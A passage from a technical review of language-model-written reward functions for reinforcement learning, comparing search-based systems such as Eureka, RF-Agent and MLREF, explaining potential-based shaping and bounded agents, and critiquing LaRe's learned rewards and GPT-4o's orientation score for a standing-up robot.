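Eureka keeps only the latest winner and forgets the rest, so a good idea with one bad weight disappears. Gao and colleagues' system, RF-Agent, stores every reward it has tried in a tree, where each reward branches off from the one it modifies. To decide where to continue, it starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

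$$\frac{Q-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}}+\sigma(v)\right)$$

$Q$ reflects the task-metric scores of a reward and its descendants. $N$ counts the visits to that branch, so the square root favours less-visited branches. The score $v$ is the language model's own forecast of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and $\sigma$ rescales it relative to the alternatives. Gao and colleagues added this forecast because early rewards on hard tasks often score near zero, and the metric then can't distinguish them. The factor $\lambda$ shrinks over time, which reduces the forecast's influence.

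The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the terms, change only the weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason from the sequence of changes that produced it, or try something deliberately different. RF-Agent trains up to 80 policies per task on one benchmark and 512 on the other, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reduce the need for repeated training.

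The system in *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of named reward terms, or modules, instead of whole rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of up to five modules. In each round, the language model adds, deletes, edits or rewrites modules in three parallel versions of the pool. The system discards versions that score too far below the best so far, and if none is left, it goes back to the previous pool.

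Half of each module's weight comes from the language model's assessment of it, and the other half from how closely the module's value rose and fell with the task metric during training. The metric therefore affects the weights as well as being used to pick the winners. This correlation is fairly weak evidence that a module is useful, since the module's value can rise with the score without having helped to raise it. Three separate searches, each with nine rounds of three versions, produce 81 policies per task. Each policy trains for 3,000 epochs, against 20,000 for the final policy, so together they use about 12 times as much training as one final run.

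One of MLREF's prompts tells the language model not to assume that behaviour "needs to be smooth, stable, or human-like", because aggressive or unstable movement might succeed. This is relevant to the claim that language models add stability to rewards, since any stable policy this search produces would arise despite that advice.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch failures that a task score can miss. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones, which a forward-speed score wouldn't reveal. ROOT stores each reward in a tree with its policy, training statistics and a description of the policy's behaviour that a model writes from videos. Language models acting as proposer, critic and strategist choose which reward to revise and how. At the end, the system picks the policy whose description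 best matches the request, even if another has a better task score.

The prompts also include survival and speed figures, with instructions to trust them over the video where the two conflict. For two of the gaits, the prompts require certain reward terms, including body height, orientation and the timing of foot contacts. In those cases an engineer has already listed much of what a good gait needs, and the language model only has to turn the list into code.

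### How much of the work does the metric do?

| System | What decides the winner | Policies trained in the search, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Task metric | Up to 400 |
| RF-Agent | Task metric, with the model's forecasts steering the search | Up to 80 or 512 |
| MLREF | Task metric, which also helps set the weights | 81 |
| ROOT | Descriptions of videos, with speed and survival figures | One per attempt, up to a set budget |
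| Robometer | No search | None |

Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF all use the task metric to choose among dozens or hundreds of trained policies, so their rewards come from a search guided by that metric as well as from the language model's knowledge. Singh and colleagues found good rewards without a language model by searching through 3,240 reward functions in the food-and-water grid.

Eureka's results suggest that the search is essential. On average, its first-round rewards did worse than the experts' rewards, even though each was the best of 16 drafts, and its rewards overtook the experts' only in later rounds. A single round of 32 drafts also did worse than two rounds of 16.

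The quality of the reward also depends on the model's knowledge. When Liu and colleagues replaced their language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o and left the search unchanged, the average score on three tasks fell to 41% of its original value. A weaker model produces worse candidates to select from with the metric.

Comparing a language model's reward with an expert's doesn't separate the effect of the terms the model wrote from the effect of searching over many candidates, unless the expert's reward gets a similar search. The review points out that if an automatic method trains dozens of candidates and the hand-written reward trains once, the final learning curves omit most of the training the automatic method used. It would be fairer to spend the same 80 or 400 runs tuning the weights of the expert's formula. If the tuned formula caught up, the language model would have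 contributed little beyond a convenient way to search. Any advantage that remained would have to come from the terms the model wrote.

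## Why can a substitute reward beat the reward it is scored by?

Suppose researchers score agents by the expert's reward formula, as in Qu and colleagues' comparison, and the language model's formula still wins when the expert's gets as much tuning. This looks odd because the agent trained on the language model's formula collects more of the expert's reward than the agent trained directly on that reward.

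With the same symbols as before ($R$ for the scoring reward, $S$ for the substitute), let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest possible return under $R$. No policy can score above it, so

$$G_R(\pi_S)-G_R(\pi_R)\;\le\;G_R(\pi^*)-G_R(\pi_R)$$

The left side is the substitute's advantage, and the right side is how far the agent trained on $R$ fell short of the best policy. If training on $R$ always found the best policy, no substitute could score higher on $R$.

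### Agents with limits

Real learners fall short because they have limited time, memory and foresight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a designer should often give such agents a reward that differs from the designer's goal, and that the best reward depends on the agent's limits.

In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and eight steps are enough to reach the worm from anywhere. With a shorter lookahead, the bird is often too far from the worm for any of its plans to reach it, and then it moves at random.

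The substitute reward had two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently in that place. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately for each lookahead depth. The substitute made no difference with no lookahead, because the bird moved at random anyway, or at eight steps or more, because the plain reward already led to the best behaviour. At depths in between it helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did as well as one that used the plain reward and looked two steps further ahead.

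In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. A bird trained on the designer's goal ate 0.0000086 worms per step, while one that moved at random ate 0.0060, about 700 times as many. A bird trained on the best substitute reward ate 0.0745. That substitute put a weight of 0.989 on doing something new and only 0.147 on eating, so it mostly rewarded something the designer didn't care about. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be ate 0.1153 per step, so the substitute made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

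Sorg and colleagues built the worm worlds themselves, so they also tried a standard problem, in which an arm with two links has to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. The usual reward is −1 per step. They let the reward include a term for the height of the tip, and the best reward they found was roughly the height minus 0.1. This reward improved results at every setting except the one where the agent's representation of the arm was coarsest. Here a dense reward beat the reward that directly encodes the goal, and its height term is the kind an engineer or a language model would write.

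A substitute reward can also help when the agent has limited time to learn. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, food was available only in closed boxes, and only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps. The agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. With a reward based on eating alone, the agent learned nothing for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

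A reward chosen this way is the best one for a particular learner, so it may not suit another. Booth and colleagues' overfitted rewards, for example, worked with one algorithm or discount factor and failed with another.

### A planner that can't see far enough

For example, suppose an agent stands in a corridor, with a distractor worth 1 one step to its left and a goal worth 10 five steps to its right. Reaching either ends the episode, and every other step gives no reward. At each step, the agent considers all the routes within its lookahead, takes the first step of the best one and plans again. If routes tie, it chooses the shorter one.

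With a lookahead of two steps, the best route goes left and scores 1, because no route to the right gives any reward within two steps. If every step towards the goal also gives a bonus of 2, two steps to the right score 4, which beats 1, and the same is true at the next square. The agent then walks to the goal and scores 10, not counting the bonuses. With a lookahead of five steps, the reward of 10 is within the lookahead from the start, so the agent needs no bonus.

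The bonus harms the planner with the longer lookahead. When the agent is one step from the goal, entering it gives a reward of 2 + 10 = 12, while stepping back and then forward twice gives 0 + 2 + 12 = 14. The agent therefore steps back, makes the same choice each time it returns to that square, and never reaches the goal.

| Lookahead | True score without bonus | True score with bonus |
|---|---|---|
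| 2 steps | 1 | 10 |
| 5 steps | 10 | 0 |

The bonus helps one agent learn the task but leads the other to pursue the wrong goal. In a similar case in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a destination. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

### Rewards that can only teach

The corridor bonus goes wrong because the agent gains 2 for a step forward and loses nothing for the step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what a bonus has to look like to avoid this. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it is. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

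$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To see what this does to an episode of $N$ steps, add the bonuses up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the episode starts, so it is the same for every policy. If $\Phi$ is zero where the episode ends, the final term is zero. Every policy's return then shifts by the same constant, so the best policy does not change.

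In the corridor, let $\gamma=1$ and let $\Phi$ be twice the number of steps the agent has advanced, falling to 0 when the episode ends. Each step towards the goal then gives a reward of 2, and each step back gives −2. The last step gives the goal's 10 minus the 8 of potential the agent has built up, which is also 2. The potential therefore spreads the 10 points evenly over the five steps. Both planners now walk to the goal, and stepping back and forth gives no extra reward.

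The condition about the end of the episode is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can finish in either of two states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the potentials are kept at the end, the agent prefers the state with no reward for any discount factor above about 0.1. In the standing-up task the effect would usually be tiny, because after 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, only about 0.00004 of the final potential remains. It could be large in the walker task, where a fall can end the episode after a few dozen steps.

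A bonus of this kind contains no information about the goal. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, it affects learning in the same way as starting the agent with different initial guesses about how much each state is worth. It works as a hint, and a bad hint slows learning without changing which policy is best.

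Most rewards that language models write don't have this guarantee. The theorem covers a bonus added to an existing reward, whereas Eureka's rewards replace the existing one, and the difference between the two formulas would be potential-based only by accident. The new formulas also mostly reward being in a good state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, contrasts ordinary shaping terms, which give the current value of $\Phi$ at every step, with potential-based terms, which reward improvement in $\Phi$. The term $e^{-20\delta}$ in Eureka's reward for the robot hand is an ordinary shaping term, so the hand can keep collecting it by holding the object close to the target. An effort penalty depends on the action, which a potential over states can't express, so changing the penalty's weight can change which policy is best.

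A reward without a guarantee of preserving the best policy isn't necessarily wrong. Ng and colleagues showed that changes without this guarantee may spoil the best policy in some environment, but there are many others where they do no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

Two rewards can look very different and have the same best policy, because a designer can add a bonus based on any potential without changing that policy. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards mostly correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and in a few cases correlated negatively while training much better policies. They take this as a sign that Eureka finds new principles of reward design. It may be, but a low correlation is not evidence that the experts had the wrong goal, because a potential-based bonus can also produce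 one.

### How much can a hint help?

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, tried to measure how informative a reward is. Earlier theory described the difficulty of an environment by its diameter, the number of steps it takes to get between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The diameter ignores rewards, so by that measure an environment that pays the maximum for every action is as hard to learn as one that pays almost nothing. Dai and Walter replaced steps with missed reward:

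$$\kappa=\max_{s,s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}(r_{\max}-r_t)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward possible in any step. The hitting cost $\kappa$ is the least reward the agent can give up, compared with receiving $r_{\max}$ at every step, when it travels between the two states for which this minimum is largest.

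Their example has two states. Staying in the first gives a reward of 0.89 per step, and staying in the second gives 0.90. In either state the agent can also try to switch, which works one time in twenty and gives the same reward as staying. The best policy is to get to the second state and stay there, but the immediate rewards don't show this because both actions in a state have the same reward. Leaving the first state takes 20 steps on average, each 0.11 below the maximum reward of 1, so $\kappa$ is 2.2. Giving the second state a potential of 0.1 makes the average reward for trying to switch 0.895 in both states, while staying still gives 0.89 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The better action in each state now has the higher immediate reward, and $\kappa$ falls to 2.1.

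Dai and Walter proved a bound on the regret of UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by being optimistic about actions it hasn't tried much. Regret is the reward a learner misses while learning, compared with the best policy. The regret bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$, and the bound on the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with $\kappa^2$. Qu and colleagues use a regret bound to explain their own result.

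They also found that a potential can at most halve or double $\kappa$ in any environment where $\kappa$ is finite and the agent can't earn the maximum reward forever. The potentials cancel on a trip from one state to another and back, so shaping can't change the total cost. It can shift cost from one leg to the other, but the leg with the higher cost always accounts for at least half the total.

Halving $\kappa$ cuts the bound on learning time to a quarter, which is useful but modest. A larger gain from a language model's reward need not come from a better goal, because the result covers only guarantees for one family of algorithms in worlds with a finite number of states. Dai and Walter expect that hints could matter more for other algorithms. Their practical advice, which applies more widely, is to first write a reward that specifies the task faithfully, then put any extra knowledge into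 a potential.

### Learned rewards before language models

Researchers trained agents on substitute rewards well before language models could write them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A network learned a reward that agreed with these choices, and the agent trained on it without access to the benchmark's own reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

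On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an agent trained on human feedback scored higher on the benchmark reward than one trained on that reward directly. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that this worked as shaping. The benchmark reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful. The human-feedback result came from a single training run, so it shows that a substitute reward can do better but gives little idea of how often.

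People may well have preferred an upright robot for its own sake, but the benchmark score can't show this. Human judges also don't reliably shape behavior well. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that artificial preferences trained better agents than human preferences did, even though they had thought people might do better in games that need a lot of exploration.

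### The better reward can change during training

If a reward's value depends on the learner's limits, it should also depend on how much the learner already knows. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a partly trained policy, training each copy briefly on a different reward, and scoring all the copies with the same task metric. Without a shared starting policy, one reward might win only because its agent had a luckier start.

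In the main task, a robot arm opens a cabinet. Three candidate rewards were compared, a dense one meant for early training and two meant for later stages. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured the dense reward. Later, a reward that specified the task more faithfully ranked first and stayed there.

The next experiment compared training schedules, with eight runs of each. Peak is the best success score during training, and final is the score at the end.

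| Schedule | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Faithful reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the dense reward, then the faithful one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then the faithful reward plus a potential | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The second row adds as much training as was used to test the rewards. This closes most of the gap in peak score but none of the gap in final score. In the last row, the potential is the agent's own value estimates from the warm-up, when its policy was still immature. The result shows that a bonus that is harmless in theory can still lead to poor learning.

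The pattern also appeared with rewards written by language models. In one set of candidates, a warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639, but in another only from 0.145 to 0.207. So on this task, which reward was better depended on how competent the policy was, though Wu and colleagues report large differences between runs. They have little evidence from other tasks, because every method reached the top score in a ball-balancing task and every method failed in a cube-stacking task.

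This is a problem for any search that judges rewards early. Liu and colleagues' system, for example, scores each reward after 15% of the training that the final policy gets. A reward that works well early in training can score highest at that point but be the wrong choice for the rest.

### Telling a better teacher from a better goal

When an independent task metric scores the results, a substitute reward can win because it guides learning better, because it captures the goal better, or both. One way to tell which is to relax the learner's limits, for example with more training, a larger network or a longer lookahead. An advantage in guiding learning should then shrink, as it did for Sorg and colleagues' bird, because the learner needs less help to do well with the plain reward.

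The result is different when the reward describes the wrong goal. Suppose that walking to the goal in the corridor ruins the floor, a loss of 12 to the owner that the reward leaves out. The goal is now worth −2 to the owner, and the distractor is still worth 1. The two-step planner goes to the distractor, which happens to be better for the owner. The five-step planner goes to the goal, so its reward rises from 1 to 10 while the owner's result falls from 1 to −2. A substitute that penalized the damage would beat the original reward here, and a still longer lookahead would not close the gap. Pan and colleagues often found the same pattern with larger networks, which earned more reward but did worse on the intended goal.

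Nobody can remove a robot's limits altogether. If the gap remains after ten times as much training, the expert's reward may have the wrong goal, or it may need a hundred times as much training. This problem doesn't arise in small worlds like the food-and-water grid, where Booth and colleagues computed the best policy exactly.

For larger tasks, a researcher can take the policy trained on the substitute and continue training it on the expert's reward, tracking both the return under that reward and the task metric. If both hold steady or rise, the expert's reward supports the good behaviour and the agent only needed help to reach it. If the return rises while the metric falls, optimising the expert's reward moves the agent away from what the metric measures. If both fall, the training is unstable and the test is uninformative. This could well happen, given how far the scores in the cabinet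 task fell from their peak by the end of training.

A third test is to use the language model's formula as the potential $\Phi$, set it to zero at the end of each episode, and add the resulting bonus to the expert's reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the language model wrote. If the agent still does better than it does with the expert's reward alone, the formula contains a useful hint, and that part of the gain isn't evidence that the expert's reward is misspecified. If the gain disappears, the answer is less clear, because a formula can lose its value as a hint when it is turned into a potential.

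## What did the latent reward experiments show?

Qu and colleagues did not run tests, such as continuing to train their agents on the benchmark reward, that would help show whether the latent reward was easier to learn from or specified a better goal. But they published their prompts, the formula for fitting the reward and a sample of the generated code, and we can answer much of the question from these.

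### From a prompt to a step reward

Qu and colleagues published LaRe, short for latent reward, in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. In LaRe, a language model chooses what to measure, and a small neural network determines how much each measurement is worth.

The prompt has two parts. The first is the same for every task. It tells GPT-4o to work out which good and bad behaviours show up in the state and action, and then to write a Python function that scores the current step on several factors, using as few state variables as possible. The second describes the task and the meaning of the numbers in the state, which Qu and colleagues took from the environment's documentation. The rest goes as follows:

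1. GPT-4o writes five functions independently.
2. GPT-4o reads all five and writes a single function that includes all their factors, plus any other important ones it can think of.
3. A program runs this function on states and actions collected at random. If the function crashes, the error message goes back to GPT-4o, which tries again until the code runs.
4. During training, a network called the decoder learns to turn the scores into one reward per step, and the agent trains on that reward.

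Without the check in step 3, none of the functions for one of the multi-agent tasks ran, and only 40% ran for the task where a robot learns to stand up. But the check catches only crashes, and no step tests whether a score measures what GPT-4o designed it to measure.

The decoder learns from the episodic total. Let $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ be the list of scores at step $t$, $f_\psi$ the decoder with adjustable parameters $\psi$, and $R(\tau)$ the total benchmark reward for episode $\tau$. The decoder's parameters minimize

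$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_\psi\big(\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The step rewards have to add up to the episode's total. One total can't determine 1,000 step rewards, but the same decoder has to produce the rewards for every step of every episode, which greatly narrows the possible step rewards. For example, if episodes with a high torso always have high totals, the decoder will learn to reward height.

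LaRe trains one policy instead of searching over many, so the concern about Eureka's 400 training runs doesn't apply. The benchmark reward still guides LaRe, because LaRe refits its decoder throughout training using the total benchmark reward from every episode.

### One robot

Qu and colleagues tested four simulated robots: one that stands up, a cheetah, a walker and an arm that reaches for a target. The agents learned with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and each method had five training runs. Like LaRe, the main methods it was compared with received only the total reward for each episode, and each divided it among the steps differently. One gives every step an equal share. Another, RD, uses the same squared-error loss as LaRe but gives its network the raw state and action instead of GPT-4o's scores.

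LaRe beat all of these methods. The comparison with RD is the clearest because the two methods differ only in what the network receives, so LaRe's advantage must come from the generated scores. Qu and colleagues give an example of how raw states can mislead the network. An agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, but a light switch is closer. Early in training, the light also tends to be on in the few episodes in which the door opens, so a network that sees both may reward the light, and the agent then learns to switch on lights. A language model that knows the task is to open the door can leave the light out of the scores.

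Qu and colleagues report that LaRe also beat the agent trained on the benchmark's dense reward in the standing-up robot task. They show the returns only as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They kept the default settings of the published TD3 code, so the dense-reward agent was not tuned for these tasks. When they repeated the comparison with three other learning algorithms, they described LaRe as comparable with dense rewards.

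### Many agents

In the multi-agent tasks, LaRe has to divide an episode's total reward among agents as well as time steps. In Cooperative Navigation, a team has to cover a set of landmarks, one per agent, without colliding. In Predator-Prey, a team of predators chases faster prey around obstacles, and a pretrained policy controls the prey. Qu and colleagues ran both tasks with 6, 15 and 30 agents. They gave LaRe only the total reward at the end of each episode, and its decoder had to produce a separate reward for each agent at each step.

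LaRe beat the other methods that had only the total reward, at every team size. Two of those methods use attention, which lets a network learn which inputs to focus on, and they did relatively badly, particularly with larger teams. When Qu and colleagues gave every agent the average of the team's rewards at each step, LaRe's performance dropped sharply. In a version where predators and prey learned together, LaRe's policies beat RD's in both roles.

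LaRe also matched or beat agents trained on dense rewards in these tasks. One possible explanation, which wouldn't apply to a single robot, is that the decoder rewarded agents for helping their teammates. Qu and colleagues changed the environments so that each agent has its own reward, but they scored the team as a whole. An agent that maximizes its own reward has little reason to drive prey towards a teammate. The decoder's rewards have to add up to a total that includes the teammate's catch, so they could give some credit to the agent that helped. If they did, the individual dense rewards were a slightly wrong goal for each agent, even though their sum was exactly the right score. Qu and colleagues didn't test this. A first test would be to give every agent the team's full dense reward, although that signal is noisy with 30 agents.

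GPT-4o may have been trained on many published solutions to these tasks, so Qu and colleagues invented a new task, Triangle Area, in which three agents have to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding three obstacles. LaRe did better than the competing methods and about as well as dense rewards. Because the task was new, GPT-4o could not have copied a known solution to the whole of it. But the task is a fairly easy test of the model's understanding, because its description names the quantity to maximize and the formula for a triangle's area from its corners is in standard geometry textbooks.

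The last set of tasks came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a battle in StarCraft II. Performance is scored by how often the team wins, which makes this the main multi-agent test with a measure separate from the reward. LaRe beat the other methods that split up a total reward on all three maps. On the map 1c3s5z, however, all of these methods, including LaRe, did worse than agents trained on dense rewards.

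Qu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mixture of unit types on this map. They used QMIX there, a learning algorithm that takes one reward for the whole team, so LaRe couldn't reward each unit for its own contribution. That is plausible, but the dense-reward agents used QMIX too. If GPT-4o's scores had captured something important that the dense reward missed, LaRe could have had the higher win rate, but on this map its win rate was lower.

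### How close is the learned reward to the benchmark?

Qu and colleagues measured how strongly each of GPT-4o's scores and each number in the raw state correlated with the benchmark reward. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Task | Raw state: average correlation | Raw state: numbers | Generated scores: average correlation | Generated scores: average number |
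|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation, 6 agents | 0.02 | 26 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Predator-Prey, 6 agents | 0.01 | 28 | 0.12 | 5.4 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.22 | 17 | 0.53 | 4.8 |
| Standing up | 0.20 | 376 | 0.49 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o reduced the 376 numbers describing the standing-up robot to about six that correlate much more strongly with the benchmark reward. This supports the claim that the scores remove irrelevant information. It only weakly supports the claim that they add missing factors, because a factor the benchmark reward ignores would tend to correlate weakly with it.

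The prediction errors support the same conclusion. Qu and colleagues compared the learned step reward with the true benchmark reward, which LaRe is not given step by step. For the reaching arm, LaRe's average error was 0.0002, against 0.004 for RD. For the cheetah it was 0.7, equal to the reward for 0.7 m/s of speed, against 9.6 for RD. They rightly present this as a success, because the aim was to recover the benchmark's step rewards from their total.

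A learned reward that matched the benchmark reward perfectly couldn't include any factor that the benchmark leaves out. For the arm, the learned reward is so close to the benchmark reward that agents trained on either one follow almost the same signal, at least in the situations where the error was measured. Any advantage over dense rewards has to come from the remaining differences.

### What the loss does to an extra factor

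Qu and colleagues' explanation is right only if the learned reward includes factors that the benchmark reward neglects, such as efficiency, but the loss makes those factors hard to retain.

Suppose the decoder has learned the benchmark reward $r_t$ exactly and now adds a bonus for steadiness, $w(s_t-c)$, where $s_t$ is a steadiness score, $w$ is its weight and $c$ is a constant. The benchmark rewards in the sum cancel against the total, which leaves

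$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(w\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-c)\Big)^2\Big]\;\ge\;w^2\,\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the lowest loss that any $c$ can give. If some episodes are steadier than others, this loss is zero only when $w$ is zero. The fit therefore removes any bonus that the benchmark total doesn't already reflect, even a sensible one.

The same holds for energy use. The benchmark reward penalises torque, so the decoder can learn a torque penalty, but the best fit is the benchmark's own penalty. That penalty was tiny compared with the reward for height in the version of the task that Qu and colleagues used. According to the Farama Foundation's page for this version, the reward divides the torso's height by the duration of a single simulation frame "to inflate rewards a little for faster learning". If a frame lasts 0.01 seconds, the value given on the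 current page, a torso one metre up earns 100 points per step, and full torque in every joint loses only as many points as 2.7 millimetres of height earns. A decoder that fitted the totals well would therefore hardly penalise effort.

Steadiness can matter during training, and this is where the explanation is most plausible. The decoder is fitted only to totals from the episodes so far, and several scores may rise together in those episodes. Suppose the benchmark reward is 20 points per metre of torso height, and total steadiness is twice total height in every early episode. A decoder that gives 20 points per metre fits these episodes perfectly. So does one that gives 10 points per metre and 5 points per unit of steadiness, because $10h+5\times2h=20h$.

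An agent trained on the second decoder earns points for steadiness before it has learned to get its torso very high. This could help it, because a robot that wobbles is likely to fall soon afterwards, and the benchmark reward doesn't reflect the problem until the torso drops. This is the same kind of confusion as with the light switch, but here the factor that gets undeserved credit happens to be useful.

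The credit for steadiness doesn't last if the agent starts to exploit it. A robot that lies still might have a height of 0.1 and a steadiness of 1. The second decoder would predict 6 points per step, but the benchmark gives 2. Once such episodes are in the data, the decoder has to move credit back to height. So steadiness can work as a temporary hint whose value depends on the data, while the reward keeps returning to the benchmark's goal. This suggests that the learned reward helps the agent learn that goal rather than giving it a better one.

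### What the propositions prove

LaRe comes with two theoretical results. The first bounds the error in the estimated reward, and the second bounds the regret. With $K$ episodes of $T$ steps, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the second is

$$\rho(K)\le\mathcal{O}\Big(T\,\|\mathcal{D}\|\sqrt{K}\,\log\frac{KT}{\delta}\Big)$$

$\|\mathcal{D}\|$ is the number of different values that the list of scores can take. Without the scores, the number of states times the number of actions replaces it in the bound.

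For example, a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 step rewards to estimate. If the reward depends only on a score with 50 possible values, there are only 50 rewards to estimate, and the bound is 200 times smaller. The smaller bound is a good reason to expect LaRe to need fewer episodes than RD.

The result requires the benchmark reward to be an exact function of the scores, $r=f^*(\phi(s,a))$, and regret is measured against the best policy under that same reward. The theory therefore takes the benchmark reward as the right goal and can't show that a reward with more factors is better.

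The bound doesn't explain a win over dense rewards either, because it compares two learners that both have to estimate step rewards from totals. LaRe makes that estimation easier, but an agent that receives the dense reward doesn't have to do it.

The theory's assumptions also don't match the experiments. Scores such as torso height are continuous, so they don't have a finite number of values to count. The algorithm in the proof chooses a policy by comparing how often the available policies would produce each list of scores, which requires a model of how the world responds to actions, and TD3 doesn't have one. The idea that a reward is easier to learn with fewer irrelevant inputs is still reasonable, and the prediction errors support it.

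### The code for the standing-up robot

Qu and colleagues print one of the functions GPT-4o wrote for the standing-up robot. They note that its height and torque factors match those already in the benchmark reward and that it adds stability, which they say helps explain LaRe's advantage over dense rewards.

The prompt's task description ends with the instruction to "Maintain safe control and prevent excessive torque norm", so GPT-4o didn't have to come up with the idea of limiting torque itself. That instruction isn't in the description on the Farama Foundation's page. The prompt also asks for the robot to stand up and stay standing, so a factor for stability is a natural reading of the request.

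The function returns six scores. To see how they behave, take three situations with made-up but plausible numbers: a robot that lies still, a robot that is halfway up and moving hard, and a robot that stands still with its limbs straight. (Halfway up, the torso is tilted 45 degrees and moves at 1 m/s while turning at 2 radians per second. The joint angles add up to 4 radians, the joint speeds have a combined size of 5 radians per second, and every joint is at full torque.)

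| Score | Lying still | Getting up | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height in metres | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Orientation: 1 minus the summed absolute orientation numbers | 0 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Torso stillness: 1/(1 + speed + turning speed) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Straight joints: 1/(1 + summed joint angles) | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Joint stillness: 1/(1 + size of joint speeds) | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Low torque: 1/(1 + size of torques) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
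| Plain sum | 4.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Lying still gets the highest possible value on five of the six scores. If the reward were the sum of the scores, the robot would lose 2.8 points per step while getting up and then gain about 0.45 points per step for standing. If getting up takes one second, or 20 steps, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the robot would lose about 51 points getting up and gain only about 37 even if it stood forever, so the best policy would be to stay on the floor.

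The orientation score is simply wrong. The simulator describes the torso's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers $(w,x,y,z)$ whose squares add up to 1. A turn by an angle $\theta$ has $w=\cos(\theta/2)$, and the other three numbers give the axis of the turn, scaled by $\sin(\theta/2)$. No turn at all is $(1,0,0,0)$. GPT-4o's comment in the code treats this as the ideal upright orientation, and the score is highest there:

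$$1-\big(|w|+|x|+|y|+|z|\big)=1-1=0$$

But in this model the unrotated pose is lying down. The Farama Foundation describes the robot's starting pose as lying, with its torso 0.105 metres from the ground and orientation $(1,0,0,0)$. To stand, the torso has to make a quarter turn, for instance to $(0.71,0,0.71,0)$, which scores $1-1.41=-0.41$. A quarter turn the other way, to $(0.71,0,-0.71,0)$, puts the robot on its head. This also scores −0.41 because the absolute values remove the minus sign.

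The score is therefore higher for lying than for standing, and it is the same for standing and a headstand. It also depends on which way the robot faces. If a standing robot turns 90 degrees to the side, each of the four numbers has an absolute value of 0.5 and the score falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

(Farama Foundation's page for the current version gives a starting height of 1.4 metres, which is hard to square with a robot that starts on the ground. If the unrotated pose were upright after all, standing and a headstand would both score 0, so the score would still fail to separate them. The prompt also lists the four numbers in the wrong order, with $w$ last, but this makes no difference to a sum.)

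### How the decoder repairs a bad score

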